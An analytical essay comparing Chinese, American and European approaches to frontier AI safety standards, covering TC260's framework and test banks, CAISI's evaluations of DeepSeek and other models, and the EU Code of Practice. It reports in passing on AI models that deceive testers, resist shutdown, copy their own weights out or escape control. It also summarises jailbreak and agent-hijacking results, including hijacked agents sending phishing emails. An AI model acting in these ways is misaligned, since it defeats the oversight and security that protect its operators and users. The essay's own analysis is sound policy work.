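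An assessor would probably grade a clinic chatbot that suggests appointment times as low risk. A mistake would waste a patient's morning, staff could correct it, and only one clinic would be affected. Suppose instead that a manufacturer lets a more capable version of the same model adjust insulin doses without a nurse's approval, and sells the product to 500 hospitals. An error could kill a patient, the system would act on its own, and one faulty update could reach patients across the country. Because all three factors have risen, a health regulator might well grade the risk as "major" or higher.

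These grades are only a guess at what a regulator would do. Sheehan and Singer call the scheme high-level and somewhat bureaucratic. It leaves adaptation to sectoral regulators, which is sensible for hospitals and banks, because a health regulator knows more than a cybersecurity committee about the consequences of a wrong dose. Version 3.0 keeps the same three factors and says that countermeasures should match the grade.

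The scheme is less suited to frontier AI because two of its three factors, application and scale, describe a product in use. A developer may have a model on its own servers that no customer has ever used but that can help design a pathogen or attack the company's network. Such a model has almost no scale and no obvious application. Only the intelligence factor would reflect the danger, and its effect on the grade would depend on how much weight an assessor gave it. Open-weight models are similarly hard to grade because nobody knows at release where people will use them.

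### Export controls as a safety risk

Rivalry is most explicit in the framework's discussion of the supply chain. In version 3.0, TC260 warns that certain countries use technological monopolies, export controls and other unilateral coercive measures to create barriers to development. It accuses them of maliciously blocking the global AI supply chain and creating a serious risk that supplies of chips, software, tools and services will be cut off. "Certain countries" refers mainly to the United States, which has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022.

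Version 1.0, published in 2024, made this complaint in almost the same terms, listing "technology barriers and export restrictions" by "certain countries" as a supply-chain risk. It named chips, software and tools as the threatened supplies, and version 3.0 adds services. The complaint's place in China's safety guidance therefore predates the recent worsening of the technology dispute.

Most of the passage falls outside safety content as defined here, because it describes a harm to China's AI industry rather than a harm that an AI system causes. There is a limited safety argument for including it, since a hospital that depends on a foreign AI service could lose security updates, or the service itself, if a government ordered the supplier to stop. But a prudent hospital would prepare for that loss whether the cause was an export ban, a bankruptcy or a fire at a data centre, so the accusation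 of malice would not change its preparations.

The proposed remedies in version 1.0 combine ordinary engineering with industrial policy. TC260 tells developers to track and repair vulnerabilities in hardware and software. It also calls for open-source technology, more diverse suppliers and joint development of AI chips and software. The committee objects to other countries' restrictions on China but not to export controls in general, since it instructs companies that provide models abroad to comply with export-control requirements.

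Version 3.0 also promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. TC260 describes it as an authoritative and open platform and wants countries to use such platforms to coordinate their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. In 2024 the committee supported an AI institution within the United Nations framework and proposed studying an "AI safety governance alliance" that would give developing countries a stronger voice. It also named APEC, the G20 and BRICS as places to cooperate. China therefore wanted to shape the venue for international cooperation on AI before version 3.0.

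The new organisation could help or hinder common safety rules. It could give more influence to the many developing countries that have little in existing standards committees. But if American and European experts stay away, its members could write standards without criticism from the main Western developers. Version 3.0 does not say how the organisation's work would relate to that of ISO and IEC, where Chinese experts also propose AI standards.

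None of this appears to have displaced or softened the passages about dangerous AI. The list of hazards grew with each version, while the complaint about export controls barely changed. The more likely harm is diplomatic, since an American official could hardly endorse a safety framework that accuses the United States of malice, even if its technical sections were excellent.

### From guidance to tests

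TC260 began turning version 1.0 into standards within months. From 26 January to 21 February 2025, it invited comments on a plan for the standards that the framework would need, according to SESEC's *TC260 Calls for Comments on the Draft AI Security Standards System*. MLex's *China releases draft AI security-standards framework for public consultation* (2025) reported that the plan covered basic concepts, management, key technologies, testing, and products and applications. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, the committee invited organisations to help draft a standard on classifying and grading AI applications. Later drafts cover subjects such as AI browsers and the protocols that agents use.

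The labelling of AI-generated content went from guidance to obligation in less than a year. In version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 asked for rules on explicit labels, which people can see, and implicit labels, which software can read in a file's data. A regulation and a mandatory national standard requiring both took effect on 1 September 2025. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States does. Labelling supports that expectation, but it is a relatively easy case because companies can label content without solving any scientific problem. Loss of control is harder to address because nobody yet has a reliable test for it.

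The generative AI requirements have a longer history and show more clearly what Chinese regulators test. They began as a technical document, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), published about six months before the framework. The committee added a clause to the October 2023 draft that requires a supply-chain security assessment of the hardware and software beneath a model. The United States also tightened its chip controls that October, so the timing is consistent with a reaction to them but does not establish the motive.

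In April 2025, the document became a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. Its requirements include audits of development software and backups of tools, but no longer include the supply-chain assessment in the 2024 text. If rivalry was the reason for including that assessment in 2024, it did not prevent the requirement from being dropped a year later.

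The standard took effect on 1 November 2025. Its "GB/T" number marks it as recommended, not mandatory, but companies have strong reasons to comply. Binding rules from 2023 require services that can influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. According to its introduction, the standard supports this registration work. A chatbot company that ignored it would have to persuade the regulator another way.

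Companies test their models against 31 risks in five classes. The standard sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk:

| Class of risk | Risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the class |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | 140 |
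| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | 20 | 40 |

These minimums total 1,130 questions. The full bank must contain at least 2,000, and the company may distribute the remaining 870 as it likes. In a bank of 2,000 questions, at least 20 per cent concern the class of risks to socialist core values. But that class also includes terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, which many countries restrict. Three of its eight risks are plainly political: subverting state power, harming the nation's security, interests or image, and promoting separatism or undermining national unity. They account for at least 150 questions, or 7.5 per cent. Two broader categories, false information and other illegal content, could raise the political share considerably, depending on which questions a company includes in them.

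Political content matters more in the tests of whether a model refuses to answer. A second bank has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it has to cover only the first two classes. A third bank has at least 500 questions that the model must not refuse, including questions about China's political system, history and national image. To pass, a company's chatbot must therefore answer some questions about Chinese politics without producing any prohibited content, rather than decline them all.

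The 31 risks do not include loss of human control or help with weapons of mass destruction. The pass mark would also be poorly suited to these risks. It requires at least 90 per cent of sampled answers to be free of all the listed risks, which may be tolerable for clumsy or offensive text. But if an assessor used a whole bank of 2,000 questions, a model could fail all 50 questions on one risk and still score 97.5 per cent. Regulators would need a separate limit for instructions on making a nerve agent, because one working answer is dangerous however many others are harmless.

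Some of the standard's non-political requirements improve ordinary safety. Service providers must check models for backdoors, separate the training environment from the one that serves the public, and repeat their safety assessment after important updates. They also need safeguards suited to the risk in medical information, psychological counselling and critical infrastructure. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, doubts that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures, given the fierce competition and rapid release of models in China. Because that competition is among Chinese companies, any resulting weakness would have a commercial rather than a geopolitical cause.

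A foreign developer could not meet these requirements with only the safety tests it runs at home, because few of those tests cover Chinese political content. This difference between blocs comes mainly from China's political system. The party would want to control what chatbots say about separatism even if its relations with Washington were excellent.

### Domestic plan, diplomacy or response to foreign research

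Sheehan and Singer considered whether version 2.0 was mainly for foreigners or for Chinese officials and companies. Its warnings about catastrophe may be little more than presentation if it is diplomacy, but they probably reflect real official concern and indicate future rules if it is domestic planning. The case for diplomacy rests on the official English translation, the calls for international cooperation, and version 1.0's stated purpose of carrying out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese government proposal. Officials encouraged this reading. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an article in the official *Science and Technology Daily*, presents the framework as a sign of China's commitment to multilateral cooperation.

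Sheehan and Singer nevertheless conclude that the framework's main audience is domestic. The first version quickly led to Chinese standards, and the CAC launched the second at Cybersecurity Week even though the UN General Assembly met in New York the following week. China brought a different initiative to that meeting, on spreading the use of AI. The standards are the stronger evidence, because a government that only wanted to impress foreigners would have little reason to recruit companies to draft a grading standard ten days later.

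Version 3.0 gives more space to diplomacy, supporting the World AI Cooperation Organization and common norms on catastrophic risk. But TC260 still launched it at Cybersecurity Week, this time in Jinan, and much of the new material is practical advice on agents. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework was not mandatory but that regulators might use it as a benchmark. Chinese companies would have to take that possibility seriously, however diplomats use the English version.

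Geopolitechs offers a more bureaucratic explanation. The CAC has been slow to make new binding law since issuing its generative AI rules, and updating the framework every year helps it keep its influence over AI policy. The article predicted that the new international organisation would represent China abroad while the CAC kept to its domestic system. If this is right, competition between Chinese agencies may help explain the annual updates. The fixed date of Cybersecurity Week also gives the drafters a deadline unrelated to events in Washington or Brussels.

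The framework could also be a response to foreign work on frontier safety. According to Jiang, Hong argued that version 2.0 brought China closer to international norms on trustworthy AI, and compared its labelling measures with American and European approaches. Much of the published research on models that deceive testers or resist shutdown comes from American and British organisations, and in version 3.0 TC260 refers to industry reports of the same behaviour. Chinese experts have clearly read this work and taken it seriously.

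The evidence that rivalry accelerated the framework is weak, since using a foreign discovery does not imply racing a foreign government. TC260 attributes its 2025 update to reasoning models and cheap open-weight models, and its 2026 update to agents. It does not cite another country's safety rules as a reason to hurry in either case. Chinese experts would have had much the same reasons to revise the list without any rivalry with the United States.

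Rivalry was more visible in the publicity for version 3.0. A state television interview with Wen, republished by the overseas Chinese news site 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), included a question about American technology executives who wanted AI companies to slow down and described China's strength in AI as a risk to US national security. The excerpts in *China Daily* omit that question and end with Wen's view that major countries need to build mutual trust and learn from each other's ways of governing AI.

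## The United States moves from "safety" to "security"

While China's cybersecurity committee was adding hazards to its framework each year, the US government took the word "safety" out of the name of the body that tests advanced AI models. The AI Safety Institute (AISI), which NIST set up in 2023, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its new instructions include assessing adversaries' AI and ensuring American dominance of international standards. Much of the testing continued, and domestic politics explains a good deal of what the government dropped, so this is a less clear case of rivalry displacing safety than it looks.

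### The new mission, task by task

When NIST announced AISI's strategy in May 2024, it named two principles: beneficial AI depends on safety, and safety depends on science. The institute was to advance that science, spread good practice and support coordination among organisations working on AI safety. A year later, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gave CAISI six tasks, which overlap with AISI's more than the change of name suggests.

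| Area | AISI, 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Advance the science of AI safety | Measure and improve the security of AI systems |
| Model testing | Assess potential and emerging risks | Assess "demonstrable" risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
| Guidance | Write guidelines on evaluating models and reducing risks | Write security guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards |
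| Developers | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Foreign models | No separate task | Compare American and adversary systems, track their adoption, look for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Work abroad | Coordinate with other countries on AI safety | Oppose burdensome foreign regulation and ensure US "dominance" of international standards |

The cyber, biological and chemical work dates back to at least November 2024, when AISI formed a task force with the defence, energy and homeland security departments to test models for national-security risks. The broader aim of a science of safety disappeared, along with civil society's role in coordinating it. The 2025 statement does not mention loss of control. The words "such as" allow it to be included, but "demonstrable" makes that harder, because a developer could call the danger speculative until a system had escaped.

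The government seems to have settled on the name late. On 29 May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a draft announcement that kept "safety" in the name and left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported that two days earlier, Lutnick had told an awards ceremony that companies wanted somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?" and had promised not to regulate. Five days after the Axios report, "safety" was dropped from the name, though no new finding about the hazards accompanied the change.

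Lutnick explained the change mostly in domestic terms. In the statement, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had long been justified as national security, a criticism of earlier American policy. Rivalry better explains the tasks concerning foreign models and international standards. The instruction to ensure dominance is hard to carry out, because the United States has only one vote in ISO and IEC and the government does not cast it. Announcing the goal gives other delegations a reason to distrust American proposals, including good ones on safety.

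### The Action Plan and the consortium

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. Many organisations use this voluntary guide, published in 2023, to identify and manage the risks of their AI systems. Deleting the references to misinformation would weaken the guide's safety content, since false output can hurt people who rely on it. But Americans dispute all three topics among themselves, so rivalry with China need not explain the order.

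The Plan's passage on international bodies is openly about rivalry. It complained that the United Nations, the ITU and other organisations had supported burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The State and Commerce departments were to use America's position in these bodies to promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence. The Plan gives American delegates grounds to block a permissive surveillance standard, which would protect people, but also to oppose a testing requirement because it costs companies money, which would weaken the text.

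Other parts of the Plan called for more safety work, including research on how AI systems work and how to control them. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the Plan's instruction to add AI to existing incident response plans. NIST held a workshop on the subject in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the resulting report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, which most people would call safety issues.

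The same month, NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which began with more than 280 organisations, as the NIST AI Consortium. Its new aims include promoting American AI technology. One of its six task groups will write "zero drafts", early versions of testing standards that NIST will hand to private standards committees. NIST also restarted a group on chemical and biological security. Another group, whose name includes "Bias Effects", works with the intelligence community's research agency on misinformation, data leaks and faulty reasoning. NIST was still studying misinformation ten months after the White House told it to remove the subject from the framework.

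### Testing with Britain, testing China

The best evidence that the work continued under the new name is CAISI's joint testing with Britain's AI Security Institute, which had also replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025. According to the AI Security Institute, the two bodies had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* described further joint work that led both companies to make security improvements. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced agreements with both governments that included national-security evaluations of its models.

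CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models were a larger departure. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American reference models. Agents built on that model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole users' passwords.

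CAISI also tested for political content and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. China's generative AI standard includes a political test too, but its criteria conflict with CAISI's. A model that described Taiwan's status as Beijing requires would probably score worse on CAISI's test. This conflict is a form of fragmentation, but it affects political content and has little bearing on whether a model helps someone make a weapon.

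The next DeepSeek evaluation was mostly about who was ahead. For NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), CAISI adapted item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions from the pattern of right and wrong answers. CAISI treated AI models as the students. The probability that model i solves task j is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ),

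where θᵢ is the model's capability and δⱼ the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time.

CAISI scored the models' capability on a scale where every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent. DeepSeek V4 scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so CAISI judged the Chinese model to be that far behind. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months.

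The choice of tests accounts for much of the difference. On three mathematics contests DeepSeek V4 scored 96 or 97 per cent and beat Opus 4.6 each time. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, it scored 44 per cent against 60 for Opus 4.6. Developers cannot easily train a model for a private test, which makes the result more trustworthy in one respect, but outsiders cannot rerun the test. Western engineers objected to WAPI's secret cipher for a similar reason. CAISI has a better reason for secrecy, because developers could train models on the tasks if it published them. It also chose its benchmarks before seeing the results.

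Figures from Britain's AI Security Institute offer a partial check. The institute found that DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had mostly been six to ten months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is consistent with this, putting GLM-5.2's cyber abilities level with those of Opus 4.6, which came out four months before it. The two institutes also assessed another Chinese model together in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published in July.

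Critics who call these evaluations a form of competition with China can point to Lutnick, who announced after the first one that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". They can also point out that, on NIST's list of the centre's publications, the assessments of named models since June 2025 are of Chinese models, with American ones used for comparison. When CAISI found weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, NIST referred readers to the companies' blog posts. The DeepSeek V4 report gives results for capability and cost but none for jailbreaks or hijacking, so it would be little help to a hospital deciding whether the model was safe to install.

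Still, CAISI published some results that did not help promote American models. In 2025 it found DeepSeek more expensive than a comparable American model, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than its closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks. NIST (2026) also reported that GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks and hijacking better than other Chinese open models, although users can still remove such safeguards. The figures look honest, but the government's choice of what to measure publicly is biased. A Chinese laboratory that published equally careful reports only on American models would deserve the same criticism.

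### Early access to models in 2026

In June 2026 the government went well beyond what AISI had done. An executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result licensing in practice.

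Export controls exist mainly to keep technology from foreign rivals, but here the government used them to take an American company's product off the market. AISI, which relied on voluntary agreements, had no such power. Such intervention is still a poor substitute for a standard. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not disclose how the framework worked. Without seeing the criteria, developers cannot prepare for them and standards committees cannot improve them.

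That autumn, President Trump spoke both for and against limits on AI. After reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies in September for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. In early November, Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China. Two weeks later, according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026), Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The remarks are consistent if "guardrails" means measures the White House can impose or lift case by case. They leave little room for a binding test that applies to everyone.

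By October 2026, the testing centre had changed its name again, from CAISI to CAISSI. That month, *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) described NASA's hurry to obey an executive order that renamed AI "super intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks for the centre as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

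The centre's weakness matters more than its name. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The government hired a director in April and fired that person within days, and the successor resigned after a few months. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money from being closer to the president.

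ABC News's report in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research was not quite right, since the centre had issued guidance on AI incidents in October. Later in November, NIST released a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until February 2027. It covers how to measure "uplift", meaning how much better people perform a task with AI's help than without it. But while NIST was still publishing methods, its list shows no assessment of a named model after one of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

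British access to American models was shrinking too. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the British institute would not get to test the two companies' newest systems, and that Anthropic had declined twice within a month. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to demand access and depends on the companies' goodwill. Competition with China may have made American models more sensitive, but a company could also refuse for purely commercial reasons.

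### Does beating China require lighter rules?

Advocates of lighter rules argue that the country with the most capable AI will gain a large military and economic advantage. Safety rules take time and money to follow, and if China does not impose comparable ones, each month that American developers spend on compliance helps China catch up. A Chinese lead would also let an authoritarian government set the terms on which everyone else uses the technology. On this view, slowing American AI development for the sake of safety could make the world less safe.

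Politicians and companies have made versions of this argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Vice President Vance's warning at the Paris AI summit that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry, and OpenAI's claim that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and disputes its assumptions that a lead in AI lasts, that regulation slows innovation, and that a faster, less regulated country is more secure.

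Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in 13 months. In CAISI's later measurements, however, American models have tended to stay about eight months ahead. Each advantage is short-lived, but American companies have kept renewing their lead, so a government that values that lead has something to lose.

Testing would use up little of that lead, however. A 30-day review takes up about an eighth of an eight-month lead, and only if the company would otherwise have released the model on the first day of the review. The delays don't add up from one model to the next, as long as the developer keeps working on the next model during the review. The race argument is therefore a very weak objection to a month of testing, though it is a serious one to rules that would halt development for a year.

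On innovation, Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment. Much of the supporting research concerns environmental regulation, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. The comparison is encouraging, but it is loose because carmakers could measure their exhaust and had years to reduce it, whereas AI developers have no comparable instrument for measuring loss of control. A badly designed AI test could waste a lot of time without making anyone safer.

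The reply on security is the most persuasive. Abiri argues that models without safeguards give adversaries tools for information warfare, spread the ability to make biological weapons, and could lead companies to deploy systems nobody can control. An engineered pathogen would kill Americans regardless of which country's model helped design it, so leading the race offers no protection. A defender of the race could rightly object that American tests won't stop a Chinese company from releasing an equally dangerous model a few months later. But those months would give the government time to prepare, and it would know from the tests what to prepare for.

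A politician who accepts the race argument can still support testing if it is presented as security. When CAISI replaced AISI, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change. MacKenzie wrote for the group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the core mission was continuing under a new name with support from both parties. Many Republicans associated "AI safety" with the Biden administration and with policing speech, but few would object to testing whether a chatbot can help make nerve gas. OpenAI, which had warned of the Chinese threat, also asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

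Events in 2026 partly support this. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), written by NIST with two security agencies, NSA and CISA, defines an "SI control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises its operator's controls. Loss of control, which was missing from CAISI's founding statement, had returned to US guidance as a security problem. The practices are voluntary. The agencies published them without restrictions on sharing, so a Chinese developer can read and use them.

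The protection has limits. A security agency has good reasons to keep some findings secret, and secret findings cannot go into an international standard. Harms that don't threaten national security, such as bad medical advice, also tend to get lower priority. The new vocabulary has spread abroad too. The international network of national AI safety institutes has replaced "Safety" in its name with "Measurement, Evaluation, and Science". In American committees, catastrophic risk has its own project, INCITS 594.

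### Hassabis's proposal for a standards body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a more permanent arrangement. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he describes a "commercial and geopolitical race" in which progress is outpacing understanding, and says he wants the United States to create a body for testing frontier models. It would be based on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Industry would provide most of the funding, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

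The body would set benchmarks and classify any model that scored above a threshold as frontier, whatever its country of origin and whether its weights were open or closed. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, and for agents that deceive people or try to bypass their safeguards. They would update the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write private ones. Once the process had proved reliable, a model would have to pass the tests to enter the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

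This body's known procedure would be a large advantage over the government's framework. Quarterly updates would also avoid the problem of ISO standards arriving after the models they were written for. But the body would write the test, run it and decide who passed, so it would not be a standards organisation in the usual sense. Hassabis leads one of the companies it would examine, and companies that pay for their examiner have some influence over it. The exemption for models below the threshold would spare start-ups and universities, but it could also exempt a small specialised model that is dangerous in one field.

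Hassabis hopes the American body would be a starting point for shared international standards, but the plan has obvious drawbacks for China. To sell its best model in America, a company such as DeepSeek would have to submit it, a month before release, to an organisation that works with the US National Laboratories on national-security tests. Beijing is promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization and would have little reason to accept an examiner supervised by Washington. Chinese developers could also publish a model's weights at home without taking the test. American companies might then be unable to deploy the model legally, but anyone in the world could still download it.

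## The European Union's systemic-risk rules and the standards behind them

The European Union can already keep a dangerous frontier model off the market, a power that Hassabis wants an American body to acquire. Its AI Act puts safety duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including American and Chinese companies that offer them in Europe. No European standard yet explains how to meet those duties, so developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice instead. JTC 21, the European standards committee for AI, is writing standards for a different part of the Act, but it fell so far behind that the EU postponed the rules those standards were meant to support.

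### Which models the duties cover

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from frontier capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread widely through the products built on a model. A developer whose model carries such a risk must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its equipment from attackers. These duties apply wherever the developer is established, as the marked-up text of the law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

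Capability is hard to measure in advance, so legislators used computation as a proxy. The law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Engineers commonly estimate the total as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. A developer with 10,000 chips, each managing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach 10²⁵ in about 29 days.

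A bigger model can still fall below the threshold. Many recent models, including leading Chinese ones, use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts towards N. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 40 billion at a time and trains on 20 trillion tokens would need 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than half the threshold, yet the model might still be the more capable of the two. The Commission can individually designate such a model as posing systemic risk, and a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it should not be classified that way.

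The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter worried more that the rules would cover too many models. Their statement accompanies the chapter in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy kept by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or take capability into account. Otherwise, a small company that trained an unremarkable model could one day face rules designed for the largest laboratories.

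### The Code of Practice, step by step

The Commission published the Code in July 2025 after nine months of drafting, with comments from companies, civil society and independent experts. Its Safety and Security chapter has ten commitments, which are easiest to follow through an example, such as a developer preparing to release a model that gives good advice on laboratory work with viruses.

The developer first writes a framework, its own rulebook for managing systemic risk, and approves it at least two weeks before release. It then lists the risks the model might pose. Four are compulsory:

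- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- help with large, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The developer must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to infrastructure, privacy or democratic processes.

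For each risk, the developer works out how the harm could happen. For example, someone without training might ask the model why an experiment with a virus keeps failing. The developer reads the relevant research, tests the model with state-of-the-art methods and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. One suitable test would compare how well novices complete laboratory tasks with and without the model.

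The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It defines measurable tiers of capability in advance, at least one of them beyond what the model can do now, and plans safeguards for each tier. It adds a safety margin in case, for example, testing missed some of the model's capabilities. If the risk is too high, the developer must hold the model back or restrict it, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

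Each company sets these limits itself, so two developers could reach opposite conclusions about equally dangerous models and both comply with the Code. Outside scrutiny partly compensates for this. Each developer must justify its decision in a report to the Commission's AI Office, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant test. After release, the developer must normally give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It usually cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

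The report is due by the day of release, but a developer acting in good faith may deliver the full version up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim report. The developer doesn't have to wait for approval before releasing the model. European officials may therefore get less warning of a new model than American officials, who can ask for access up to 30 days before release.

Rivalry between governments could also limit what the AI Office learns. The developer's report to the office must be complete, unless national-security laws that apply to the developer require redactions. If the US government classified the results of a test of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, the office might never see them, even though the model was on sale in Europe.

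The chapter also requires developers to protect against theft. At a minimum, they must plan for insiders, including a model trying to copy itself out, and for outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Foreign intelligence services are not mentioned in that minimum, but developers must also plan for any other attackers they expect. A leading American or Chinese laboratory would probably have to include the other country's intelligence services.

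A model is exempt from the security commitment if anyone has published the weights of a more capable one. This is reasonable, since a thief could download the better model instead. But Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so each release may reduce the security that the Code requires of their Western competitors, even if no government asks for the change.

The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. After learning that their model was involved, developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model that copies its own weights elsewhere), ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The remaining commitments cover who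 in the company is responsible for each task and which records the company keeps.

The four compulsory risks are closer to other countries' lists than political rivalry would suggest. China's AI Safety Governance Framework also warns of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the American testing centre examines models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. A developer could reuse much of its evidence in all three places. The European text does more to turn the warnings into a procedure with deadlines.

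### Signatories and the Commission's powers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral had signed the Code by August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and criticised the rest, especially the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign any of it, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

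American companies therefore made different choices, which suggests that business and legal interests influenced them more than nationality did. The law still applies to Meta despite its refusal. The European Commission (2025) presents the chapter as a way for developers to show that they comply, so a company that doesn't adopt it has to show this another way.

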